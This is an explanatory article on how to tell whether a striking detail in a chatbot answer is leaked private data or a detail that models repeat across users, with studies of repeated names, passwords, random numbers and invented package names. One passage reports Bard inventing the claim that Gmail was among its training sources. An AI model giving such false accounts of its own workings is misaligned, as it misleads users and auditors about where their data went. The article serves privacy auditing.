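# Telling memory leakage apart from convergent generation in language model outputs

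## What could explain a striking detail in a chatbot's answer?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes by predicting text one small piece at a time. Sometimes the text contains a name, number, phrase or fact so specific that the reader thinks the program could not have produced it by chance. Such a striking detail is sometimes a leak of private data, as many readers assume. In other cases, strangers who make the same request get the same detail, because many models repeat a small stock of invented names.

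In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot for a short story about a software developer, and the chatbot names the hero Marcus Chen. The user works with a real software developer of that name. The user hasn't mentioned him in this conversation, but pasted some work emails into the same chatbot in the spring.

The name may have come from the user's own stored data, such as those emails. It may have come from another customer's data, sent to the wrong place by a fault. The model may have memorized it from training text. The user's latest messages may have held enough clues for the model to produce it. Or Marcus Chen may be the name this model usually gives a software developer in a story, and the colleague happens to share it.

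### How a model arrives at a name

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 English characters for its Claude models. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The drawing step is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers.

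A name is a short series of such draws. Suppose (the figures are made up) that the probability of "Marcus" as a character's first name is 0.70, and that the probability of "Chen" as the surname after "Marcus" is 0.90. Then 0.70 × 0.90, or 63%, of the stories will include a Marcus Chen, even with no private data involved.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

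p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 the share of "Marcus" rises from 0.70 to about 0.91, and at T = 2 it falls to about 0.52, still well ahead of "David". More randomness therefore makes a favourite name less common but doesn't eliminate it. At T = 0 the software takes the most probable token, though Anthropic warns that identical inputs can give different outputs even then. Generating the story one more time therefore proves little. A leak is still possible if the second story is about David, and a second story about Marcus Chen could still be the result of the model favouring that name.

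The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give preferred answers. In one common form, people rank alternative answers, and training shifts the model towards the higher-ranked ones.

The probabilities also depend on the context, which is all the text the model receives before it answers. The user sees only part of this text. Besides the conversation, it can include hidden instructions from the company, notes from earlier chats, and documents that the software looked up and inserted (a process called retrieval).

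Chatting with a model changes its context but not its weights. In *Training is not the same as chatting*, Simon Willison (2024) compares the model to a function without memory that takes in text and returns a continuation, so each new conversation starts from nothing. He quotes an Anthropic engineer who describes one unchanging model file running on tens of thousands of identical servers. A model may answer better after a user complains, but *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that the improvement disappears once the complaint is no longer in the context. So if the model is fixed, a fact that one person types cannot later appear in someone else's story by way of the weights.

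Newer products complicate this picture, but a model's weights still change only between versions, never in the middle of a reply. Willison (2025) revised his own account when ChatGPT began to draw on past conversations in new chats. That feature puts old material into the context without changing the weights. The interval between versions can also be short. Cursor, which makes a programming editor, trains on its users' interactions and says it produces a new version about every five hours, whereas it puts the usual interval at other companies at a few months.

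### Five explanations and their remedies

If a memory feature or a retrieval step placed the emails from the spring in the context, the story is a case of memory leakage, meaning that a detail from stored user data has appeared where the reader did not expect it. When the data are the user's own, no outsider has learned anything yet. Any harm comes later, for instance if the user publishes the story without noticing whose name is in it. The user can usually fix the problem alone, provided they pick the right control. According to OpenAI, asking ChatGPT not to mention something again changes later answers but does not delete the chat, file or email it came from.

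A cross-user leak is memory leakage in which one user's data reaches another. Perhaps someone else at the company wrote to the chatbot about Marcus Chen, and a fault in the service attached that text to the wrong request. This is the most serious possibility, since a fault that exposes a name to one person may be exposing far more to others. Users can't fix it by changing their own settings, so the provider has to find and stop the fault and work out whom it affected.

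A detail can also come from the model's weights, through memorization. A model has memorized a text when it has stored that particular text in a way that lets it reproduce it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) reports that researchers extracted an entire *Harry Potter* book, nearly word for word, from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. OpenAI's help page says that its models keep no copies of their training data. That is fair if it means that the models have no library of documents to consult, but it would mislead anyone who concluded that they cannot reproduce passages.

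The text a model memorizes may include users' old chats. OpenAI lists information from users among its training sources. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed the policies of the large providers and found that by September 2025 all of them relied on users to opt out of data collection. At OpenAI, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down could make a whole conversation available for training even after the user had opted out. Models can also reproduce material from post-training, as Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Extracting alignment data in open models* by extracting much of it from openly published models. In the Marcus Chen case, the emails cannot be in the model's weights if it finished training before the spring.

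In principle, anyone who finds the right prompt can extract a memorized private fact, and deleting the original chat does not remove it from a finished model. Developers can remove personal data and duplicates before they train the next model. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, found that training data gets easier to extract as models grow and as the data repeats, so removing duplicates should help. For models already in use, there are removal requests and filters. Most people first think of telling the model not to reveal their birthday or home address. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) starts from that idea and observes that it assumes such an instruction can work in practice.

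A model can infer a fact without having a stored record of it. Suppose the user had pasted in a bug report signed "mchen" and mentioned that Marcus was on holiday. The model could easily combine these clues into a full name. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that models could infer personal attributes from text in the prompt, and that neither anonymizing the text nor the models' safety training effectively prevented this. The clue may be quite indirect. *Beyond PII* (2025) gives the example of a landmark that reveals a city. Models can also draw on general statistics. *Hubble* (2025), a study built on models trained for memorization research, notes that a model can learn which birthplaces and universities are likely for a given nationality. An inferred fact can be both correct and sensitive, so the privacy problem is real, but there is no database entry to delete.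 The remedies are to supply less revealing text or to train models not to make such guesses.

The remaining explanation is convergent generation, the tendency of tuned models to give the same few details across separate conversations, users and sometimes companies. Many papers call it mode collapse. In *AI Names*, Voss asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 one hundred times to name a software developer in a novel, and it answered Marcus Chen every time. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (2026) describes another invented character who recurs across several popular chatbots, so the tendency is not limited to one company. Real people also have these names, as *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) acknowledges, so some users are bound to know one. If convergent generation produced the colleague's name, none of his data has leaked. Deleting memories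 will not keep the name out of the next story, but asking for a different name probably will.

These explanations can overlap. Even if the emails were in the context, the model might have written "Marcus Chen" without them. Finding the name in the user's stored data therefore shows that a leak was possible, but not whether the stored copy affected the story.

### Why the text alone rarely settles the matter

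A model's output is not labeled with its source. The same sampling step produces the name "Marcus Chen" whether its probability came from an email in the context, a page in the training data or a tendency learned in post-training.

A long match is better evidence of copying than a short one, and a name is very short. Cooper gives the usual minimum for claiming that a model has reproduced memorized text as 50 tokens in a row, or about 37 words, because shorter matches may be coincidence. Even when a match is long, the prompt needs checking, since a chatbot that repeats the first line of a novel after the user has typed it in has only followed an instruction. A full page of someone's private correspondence would be strong evidence of copying, but it would not show whether the copy was in the model's weights or in its context.

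The lack of an exact match does not rule out memorization either. Barbero and colleagues compared outputs with training examples by meaning as well as by spelling, and estimated that string matching would have missed at least nine-tenths of what they could extract. In one case, the model reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic problem but changed most of the wrong options. This caution applies to documents and exercises rather than to a two-word name, where similarity of meaning does not help.

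A chatbot can produce a correct email address or phone number by using clues in the prompt, without having memorized it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in 32 languages in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* They gave models the text that came just before an email address or phone number in the training data and checked whether the models completed it correctly. The largest model did so for about 1% of email addresses. In those successes, the longest stretch of characters shared with the prompt covered on average 90% of the address, compared with 50% in the failures. Many of the successes with phone numbers came when the prompt already contained a nearly identical number, such as a fax line one or two digits away. When the researchers excluded prompts with strong clues, the success rate fell close to zero. These were fairly small models of an older type,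 so the result does not rule out that current chatbots memorize personal data.

Asking the chatbot where it got the name is no better, because a model's explanation of its output is also generated text, produced by the same process as the story. When asked about its training in March 2023, Google's chatbot Bard listed Gmail among the sources. Willison (2023) recounts that the claim was a fabrication and that Google firmly denied it.

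### The two errors an auditor can make

Anyone who investigates such a case can go wrong in two ways. One is to mistake a common output for a leak. A blogger named Voss nearly did this when Claude kept offering "Voss" as a surname for characters. The blogger first suspected that Claude somehow had access to their name, but a quick web search showed that other people were also getting "Voss" very often.

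That false alarm wasted a few minutes. In a company, one might send engineers looking for a nonexistent fault, or lead to a public accusation that is hard to withdraw. It also leads people to fix the wrong thing. Luo and colleagues think this has happened in research on personal data, where mistaking clues for memorization has inflated estimates of risk and misdirected the defences. Similarly, a user who deletes every stored memory and then sees the name Marcus Chen in the next story may wrongly conclude that the delete button does not work.

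The other error is to dismiss a real leak as invention. The fault then goes unfixed, and the people whose data are leaking do not know that they need to act. Evidence may also be lost. Mireshghallah and Li give thirty days as the standard retention period for Claude users who had opted out of training under the September 2025 policy, so the relevant conversation may be gone if an inquiry begins in the third month. Companies may also have legal duties. Jungco (2026), in *Public AI App Data Exposure*, advises those whose data may have leaked through a public AI app to verify the exposure, preserve the evidence and assess whether they have to notify anyone. Saving the full conversation and noting the time and model version takes little effort, and it makes sense to do so before deciding which explanation is more likely.

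Knowing about convergent names helps guard against the first error but makes the second easier to make. "That's just what the model calls developers" is a good explanation only if it is true for the request in question. When Brzozowski and Chung asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 30 biographies of fictional experts, the name Marcus Chen appeared in none of them, even though the same model gave Voss the same name 100 times out of 100.

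## How often do models repeat the same invented details?

Claude Sonnet 4.5's two results for Marcus Chen, 100 out of 100 and 0 out of 30, are both base rates. A base rate is how often a detail appears in outputs to a given kind of prompt when the model has no access to relevant user data.

### Names in fiction

Voss put nine roles into the template "I need a name for xxx in a novel", told the model to output only the name, and ran each request 100 times. The spaceship pilot was Kira Voss in 31 runs, Kira Vance in 19 and Kira Vex in 10. Including other first names, the surname Voss appeared in 40 of the 100 runs. "A woman living in York, UK" was Eleanor in all 100 runs, with 15 different surnames. "The protagonist", a role with no job or place, produced 55 different names, and only one of the 100 answers was Marcus Chen.

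Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measure this kind of repetition as the chance that two characters picked at random share a name. If name i occurs cᵢ times among N characters, the chance is

Σᵢ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Applied to six of Voss's lists, the formula gives:

| Role | Most frequent answer | Times in 100 | Chance that two runs agree |
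|---|---|---|---|
| a software developer | Marcus Chen | 100 | 100% |
| the protagonist's wife | Eleanor | 80 | 65% |
| a woman living in York, UK | Eleanor Hartley | 50 | 29% |
| a spaceship pilot | Kira Voss | 31 | 14% |
| a plumber | Mario Castellano | 17 | 5% |
| the protagonist | Mara Chen | 11 | 3% |

Mozo Quesada and colleagues applied the measure to whole stories. They asked 20 models (counting text, image and reasoning variants separately) for stories built around five given images or words, in English, Spanish, French and German. With no instructions about names, two characters from the same model shared a name 7.3% of the time on average, and a model's most common name went to about 21% of its named characters. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest rate of shared names, 18.8%, and called 75 characters Elias in about 200 stories. One variant of Qwen 3.5 had a rate of 1.4%. In *Elias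 in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) also found the name Elias in 26.5% of nearly 20,000 generated stories.

The number of real people with a name is a poor guide to how often a model will produce it. The five most common names in the English stories were Elara, Tiber, Leo, Elias and Maya, and none of them is among the five most popular in the US birth register that the researchers used. In French, Leo leads both lists, but it accounts for 16.6% of characters and 0.7% of births.

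Users sometimes forbid names that models overuse, such as Elara. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave each model a list of its own 20 most frequent names to avoid, the share of the most common name fell from about 21% to 8%, but other names became common instead. Gemma 3 stopped using Tiber and named 44 characters Hemlock. Llama 3.3, which had rarely named its characters, named 78 of them Zorvath when given the list. Telling models to avoid clichéd names in general made no significant difference, and neither did letting them reason before answering. A very odd name may therefore be one that a model uses when the user has forbidden its usual names.

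### The "Ghost Couple"

Brzozowski and Chung's work grew out of a different project, in which Brzozowski and other colleagues were examining models trained on text that Claude had written. The name Dr. Elena Rodriguez kept appearing in five unrelated subject areas. Searching for her online led them to a larger group of experts who do not exist.

To find out where the names came from, they wrote three sets of 30 prompts, asking for one, two or three fictional experts. The experts range from a neuroscientist in a short story to the co-investigators on a fake grant proposal. In March and May 2026 they sent the prompts to nine versions of Claude, ten versions of GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at a temperature of 1.0. (GPT did not get the three-expert prompts, and only some versions got the two-expert ones.) They ran each prompt once per version, unlike in Voss's study, so a rate of 66% means a name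 appeared in 20 of 30 different requests. This measures how widely a name spreads across requests, but it cannot give the base rate for any one request.

The most frequently repeated names differed between model families. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne in 93% of the requests for one expert and paired it with Lena Petrova in 37% of the requests for two. GPT's most frequent name was Elara Voss, at no more than 23%, and it had no regular pairing. In Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, Elena Vasquez appeared in about two-thirds of the requests for one expert. Marcus Chen appeared in none of those, but in 30% of the requests for two. Vasquez and Chen are the "ghost couple" of the paper's title. In Claude Opus 4, they appeared with a third expert, Amara Okafor or Amara Okonkwo, in 20% of the requests for three.

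The paper says that such pairs occur together far more often than chance would allow. Its own figures allow a check. If the two names were independent, the share of answers containing both would be the product of their separate shares. These are the five Claude versions in which the pair appeared most often:

| Claude version | Elena Vasquez | Marcus Chen | Both, if independent | Both, observed |
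|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 60% | 30% | 18% | 23% |
| Opus 4 | 37% | 27% | 10% | 20% |
| Opus 4.1 | 23% | 20% | 5% | 13% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 27% | 23% | 6% | 10% |

The evidence that the names go together is weak for Sonnet 4, which has the highest pair rate. The pair appeared in 7 of 30 answers, where 5.4 would be expected if the names were independent. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, at least 7 would occur by chance about one time in five. The evidence is stronger for Opus 4, where the pair appeared in 6 answers against an expected 2.9, a result that would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. Across all nine versions, the pair appeared in 26 answers where about 13 would be expected, so the names probably go together.

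It is still unclear why the two favourite names appear together. Some of the 30 prompts allow for many characters, such as the faculty of a university department, and others for only two. Outputs with more names will contain both favourites more often, even if the model has no tendency to pair them. Running a single prompt for two scientists a few hundred times would show whether it has that tendency.

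The rates also changed between versions, sometimes quickly. The name Elena Vasquez appeared in 20 of 30 answers from Sonnet 4 but in only 2 of 30 from Sonnet 4.5, released four months later. Brzozowski and Chung interpret the decline as deliberate suppression by Anthropic, but they cite no statement from the company, and a change in training data could have had the same effect. In the larger Opus models, the name went from 30% to 16%, back up to 30%, and then to 23% and 10%, which is not the steady decline the paper describes. With 30 prompts per version, most of those changes could be noise, though the drop in the Sonnet models is too large for that. The paper also reports that the first name Priya replaces Elena in later Claude outputs.

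The study's text and tables don't always agree. They give the rate for Elena Vasquez in Sonnet 4 as 66%, 67% and 73% in different places. The first two are both 20 out of 30, truncated or rounded, but 73% would be 22 out of 30. Truncation and rounding also explain why Elena Rodriguez appears at both 16% and 17%.

The names have since spread beyond chatbots. Searches for the Claude couple returned 515 web addresses, 460 of which (89%) showed both names in the title or description. That high share is to be expected, because most of the queries contained the names. The team page of a Spanish-language site about volcanoes describes Dr. Elena Vasquez as having spent three months on the rim of a crater and Dr. Marcus Chen as having witnessed eleven eruptions. A ready-made website template uses Elena Vasquez as a placeholder reviewer, so her name can appear on the site of an owner who has never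 used a chatbot. 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* describes a company that sold supposedly human medical research and listed an Elena Vasquez as founder. The company removed her after 404 Media published a story about it.

Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo, a public research archive run by CERN, for two journals that do not exist and found 1,655 fake papers. The papers' stated publication dates range from 2020 to 2023, but according to the archive's records, 99% were registered in March and April 2026. The monthly counts, 991 and 666, add up to slightly more than the total. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers. The researchers stress that they did not search for her name, although they picked the two journal titles from papers by authors on their list. Most of the other frequent authors, such as Liam Chen with 74 papers, did not have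 names that the models had favoured in the tests.

A web search is a poor way to check whether a chatbot's Elena Vasquez is a real researcher whose details have leaked, since it may well turn up a fake biography and list of publications. Brzozowski told 404 Media that the names may also soon stop identifying particular models, as the fake pages become training data for all of them.

### Passwords and random numbers

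*Vibe Password Generation*, an early 2026 study by the security company Irregular, shows why a chatbot could give a user the exact password on a colleague's server without leaking it. Nearly everyone would call such a match a leak, because a password, unlike a name, doesn't look like something two people could come up with independently.

Irregular sent Claude Opus 4.6 the request "Please generate a password" 50 times, each in a fresh conversation. The 50 answers contained only 30 different passwords, and one of them, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, came up 18 times. By the formula used above for names, two such requests have about a 13% chance of returning the same 16 characters.

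Password-strength calculators rated a password of this kind at about 100 bits because they assume that each character came from a fair random draw. A strength of n bits means roughly 2ⁿ guesses, so a 100-bit password would be impractical to guess. Irregular instead measured how predictable each position was across the 50 examples and estimated about 27 bits, which a standard computer can break in seconds. Even 27 bits overstates the strength of the most common password, since an attacker who tried it first would have been right in 36% of these cases.

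GPT-5.2 appears much less repetitive if one counts only exact repeats. Among the first passwords in its 50 answers, just one occurs twice. But nearly all of them begin with "v", and 18 share the same first eight characters, `vQ7!mZ2#`. Gemini 3 Flash never repeated a password exactly, yet 41 of its 50 begin with an upper- or lower-case K. Someone who recognizes only the start of a password has therefore seen a far more common kind of repeat than someone who recognizes all of it.

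Irregular ran its main tests at a temperature of 0.7, a value picked by the coding agent that wrote the test scripts. At 0.0, Claude gave its most common password in all 10 runs. At 1.0, the highest setting Claude allows, that password still came up in 2 of 10 runs. Ten runs are too few to show whether the rate at 1.0 was lower than at 0.7. A reader of Schneier's (2026) *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords*, which reported the results, replied that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had not repeated a password in several tries, although its first 50 all started with a capital letter. This is one person's experiment, but it again suggests that a rate for one model may not hold for another.

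These passwords also appear online. Irregular searched the code-sharing site GitHub for short fragments typical of Claude and Gemini passwords and found dozens of results, including test code and setup instructions. The same string can therefore appear in a company's files and in a stranger's chat because a model generated it both times.

Models also repeat themselves when asked for random numbers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports asking a model to make several kinds of random choice, 200 times each. Asked for a whole number from 1 to 100, the model gave 42 in 78% of the calls, and from 1 to 10 it gave 7 in 97%. Its coin flips came up heads 85% of the time. When told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of the calls, much as models forbidden to use certain names moved on to new ones. For models from five other families, the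 favourites between 1 and 100 were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. A chatbot that seems to guess a user's lucky number may be giving the number it usually gives.

### Software packages that do not exist

Programmers often use packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that they download by name from a public registry. Models that write code sometimes tell users to install packages that don't exist. Attackers can publish a package under an invented name and wait for people to install it, so security researchers have counted these inventions with some care.

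Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models and found 205,474 different invented package names. To see whether the names recur, they reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each. In 43% of cases the same invented name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. About 3% of the names recurred exactly once. Most of the names were therefore either fixed answers to the prompt or nearly one-off accidents.

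The 43% applies to names that had already appeared once, not to everything a model makes up. Names with a high base rate are more likely to appear in a first run, so the test selected for them. Anyone investigating a suspicious output makes the same selection, because they also start from a detail that has already come up.

The rerun test used models from 2023 and 2024. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the larger study on five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. Each prompt ran only once per model, so the study could not measure repetition within a model. Of the 2,282 different invented names, 104 came from all five models. Churilov suggests that the models share training text that uses a package's informal name, or that they extend the same naming conventions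 too far. Models from companies that share no user data can therefore invent the same name, though for most names they don't.

An earlier version of Churilov's study counted 127 shared names. A check against the live registries showed that 26 of them were not invented. The code had correctly used the name by which a program loads a real package, which can differ from the name people use to download it. The accuracy of a leak count also depends on the rule for what counts as a match.

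### How to measure a base rate

The user whose story featured Marcus Chen may want to know how often that name would appear without a leak. Voss's 100 out of 100 is only a rough guide, because Voss asked for a bare name and the user asked for a story. To measure the rate, the user would need to rerun the original request many times, changing nothing except that the model has no access to data about the colleague.

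The rate has to be measured on the same model version that wrote the story, and version labels are not always reliable. During Churilov's test, DeepSeek's service accepted requests under a general name that nominally meant V3.2, but some replies carried the identifier of a V4 model, so it is best to save the identifier returned with every answer. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) keeps good records. It logs the requested and returned identifiers for six services, along with the settings sent and those that remained unknown, and all its calls took place within three minutes on 1 September 2026. If the provider has already withdrawn the version that wrote the story, the successor's rate can be used instead, but it is unknown how close the two rates are. The name Elena Vasquez, for example, became less frequent between two Sonnet models.

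The test prompt should match the original in wording and language. Irregular found that the coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, usually called a proper random-number tool when asked to "generate" a password, but made up the password itself when asked to "suggest" one. Irregular used Claude through a programming interface, without the hidden instructions that Anthropic's apps add, and warns that the apps may behave differently. A user who saw the name in an app should therefore test in that app, with a clean account and with memory, files and search turned off. Search may be on even in a new conversation, as it is by default in one of the six services in the lottery test.

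Each run needs a fresh session, because a model asked for 100 names in one conversation has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of favourite numbers, cites tests on 11 models in which asking for many values at once gave different results from asking for them in separate calls.

Before the first run, the investigator should write down what will count as a match. For the colleague, a match might be the full name "Marcus Chen", any Marcus, or any Chen who writes software. Deciding afterwards makes it tempting to choose a definition that fits the results.

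The number of runs determines how much the result can say. A count of k matches in n runs gives an observed share p = k/n, and the true rate may lie some way above or below it. A common way to express this is the Wilson interval, which Churilov also uses:

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, intervals calculated in this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. If the user ran the request for a story 200 times and Marcus Chen appeared in 126 of them (63%, the made-up rate from the earlier example), the interval would run from 56% to 69%. Some of the results above look like this:

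| Test | Matches | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer named Marcus Chen | 100 of 100 | 100% | 96–100% |
| Spaceship pilot named Kira Voss | 31 of 100 | 31% | 23–41% |
| Claude's favourite password, temperature 0.7 | 18 of 50 | 36% | 24–50% |
| The same password, temperature 1.0 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 6–51% |

For a common detail, 100 runs are usually enough. Rare details need many more, because 100 runs will often produce no match. A detail that appears in 1% of answers would be missing from all 100 runs more than a third of the time. Zero matches in 30 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 11%, and zero in 100 with a rate of nearly 4%. Lowering that limit to 0.4% takes about 1,000 runs without a match.

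The interval accounts only for random variation between runs, not for a wrong model version or a prompt that differs from the original, and even thousands of runs won't correct for either. The count should also exclude the story that prompted the test. The user ran the test because Marcus Chen was in that story, so including it would add a guaranteed match. With only ten reruns, that could raise the rate from zero to 9%.

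## Why do tuned models converge on the same details?

After pre-training alone, a model can continue a story with almost any name it has read. Post-training, which usually has up to three stages, makes a few of those names far more likely than the rest. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did in successful attempts. Any of these stages can narrow a model's choice of names, but the theory of how this happens is clearest for preference training.

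### How a slight preference grows

Many forms of preference training use a reward, a number r(y) that estimates how much raters would like the answer y. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing reward by itself pushes a model towards a single answer. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then looks for the probabilities π that maximize

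Σ π(y)·r(y) − β · Σ π(y)·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the original model gave to the answer. The second sum, called the KL divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best solution, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so r(y) − β·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

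π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the results still have to be rescaled to add up to one. Because the reward is in an exponent, small differences in reward can change the probabilities a lot. With β = 0.1, if one answer's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by e², or about 7.4.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that this solution leaves some probability to every answer the original model could give. In theory, the tuned model therefore cannot pick Marcus Chen every time, but it could pick him 99.9% of the time, and a user could hardly tell the difference.

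The formula alone does not explain why tuned models converge on Marcus. Marcus and David are equally good names for a software developer. If they earn the same reward, exp(r/β) is the same for both, and training does not change the ratio of their probabilities.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that the rewards are not quite equal, because raters slightly favour familiar text. They call this typicality bias, and they connect it to findings in psychology that people tend to like what they have seen before and what is easy to read. They use the original model's own probabilities to measure familiarity, so that the reward becomes

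r(y) = r_true(y) + α·log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the real quality of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, which cancels out.) Putting this into the solution gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

The bias thus raises the original probabilities to a power greater than one. Suppose α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, which makes the power 5. A name that was twice as likely as an equally good rival is now 2⁵ = 32 times as likely. If there are twenty equally good names and one starts out twice as likely as each of the others, its share rises from about 10% to 63%.

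Among answers of equal quality, tuning has the same effect as lowering the temperature, in this example from 1 to 0.2. A user can't easily undo this by raising the temperature. Raising the tuned model's temperature from 1 to 2 halves the exponent from 5 to 2.5, which still leaves the favourite nearly six times as likely as its rival.

### Do raters really prefer familiar text?

The main evidence in *Verbalized Sampling* comes from HelpSteer, a public collection of answers with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and computed each answer's probability under a base model, meaning a model before post-training. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about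 0.07. An answer one standard deviation above average in relative familiarity was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher helpfulness rating than an answer one standard deviation below.

This is good evidence that familiar answers get higher ratings, but weaker evidence that familiarity is the reason. Equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both easier to predict and more helpful. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Neither 0.57 nor 0.65 can therefore be used directly in 1 + α/β, and the power of 5 above is only an illustration.

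In the paper's second test, each of five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability more often than chance on each of four collections of preferences. The text gives the excess over chance as 4 to 12 percentage points, but the chart shows values as low as 51.6%, an excess of 1.6 points. This test did not match the answers for correctness, so some of the agreement may mean only that better answers are also more probable. GPT-4 rated the answers in one of the four collections, so human psychology can't be the direct cause of the agreement there.

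If post-training suppresses alternatives without erasing them, a different request should bring some of them back. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer. In creative writing, this raised a measure of diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level under an ordinary request. The probabilities may add little to this effect, though. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as asking for many answers without probabilities, or slightly worse. Human raters in the original paper also found little difference between the two methods for jokes. On a scale from 1 to 4, they scored the variety of single jokes at 1.83, of jokes from a plain list at 2.93, and of jokes with probabilities at 3.01.

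### Much of the narrowing comes earlier

Typicality bias acts on preference ratings, but models often lose much of their variety before they reach that stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that comes with its training data and intermediate versions. They generated 16 answers to each prompt on 15 kinds of task and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's diversity:

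| Version of OLMo 3 | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | single stage | 93% |

The Think version learned from text by only two other models, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues think this explains why Think lost more variety early on. But Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data. The versions in the last row had no training in creative writing, and their stories beat the base model's only about half the time, so their results don't show that reinforcement learning is harmless. The fully trained versions' stories won more than 97% of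 the time, so the loss of variety came with a large gain in quality.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found the same early drop in two other model families. They measured how predictable the stories from each training stage were to an unrelated base model, and nearly all of the change came with fine-tuning. They also tested whether training makes a model prefer predictable stories more strongly when it acts as a judge. If it did, using models as raters would strengthen typicality bias with each generation. Their best estimate of the shift was less than one percentage point in every case, although the data could not rule out a shift of about five points on the most unequal pairs. The models tested in both families had only 7 billion parameters.

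*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's diversity towards that of its target data, depending on the model and the data. Whether tuning reduces variety therefore depends largely on what the examples contain and what the base model already prefers.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested the second of these. They fine-tuned a Llama base model on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors, none of them about time or the other four topics they planned to test. The tuned model still developed a favourite comparison for most of the topics, such as time as a river. When they added one example that called time a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. It took five to seven copies of the sandwich example to change the result. Even without any tuning,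 the base model compared time to a river in 87% of its answers when the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help."

These were small experiments with one kind of creative task, but a much broader test also found the favourites in base models. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked models for one-word answers in 96 categories, such as a tree or a tool. When base models ranked the most popular answers from 105 models, they put the overall winner first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In the largest model that Parikh followed through training, fine-tuning raised the share of answers matching the winner from 23% to 54%, and the later stages added little. So the name a chatbot uses most may already have been mildly favoured before any training on rated answers.

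### Elias and the lighthouse

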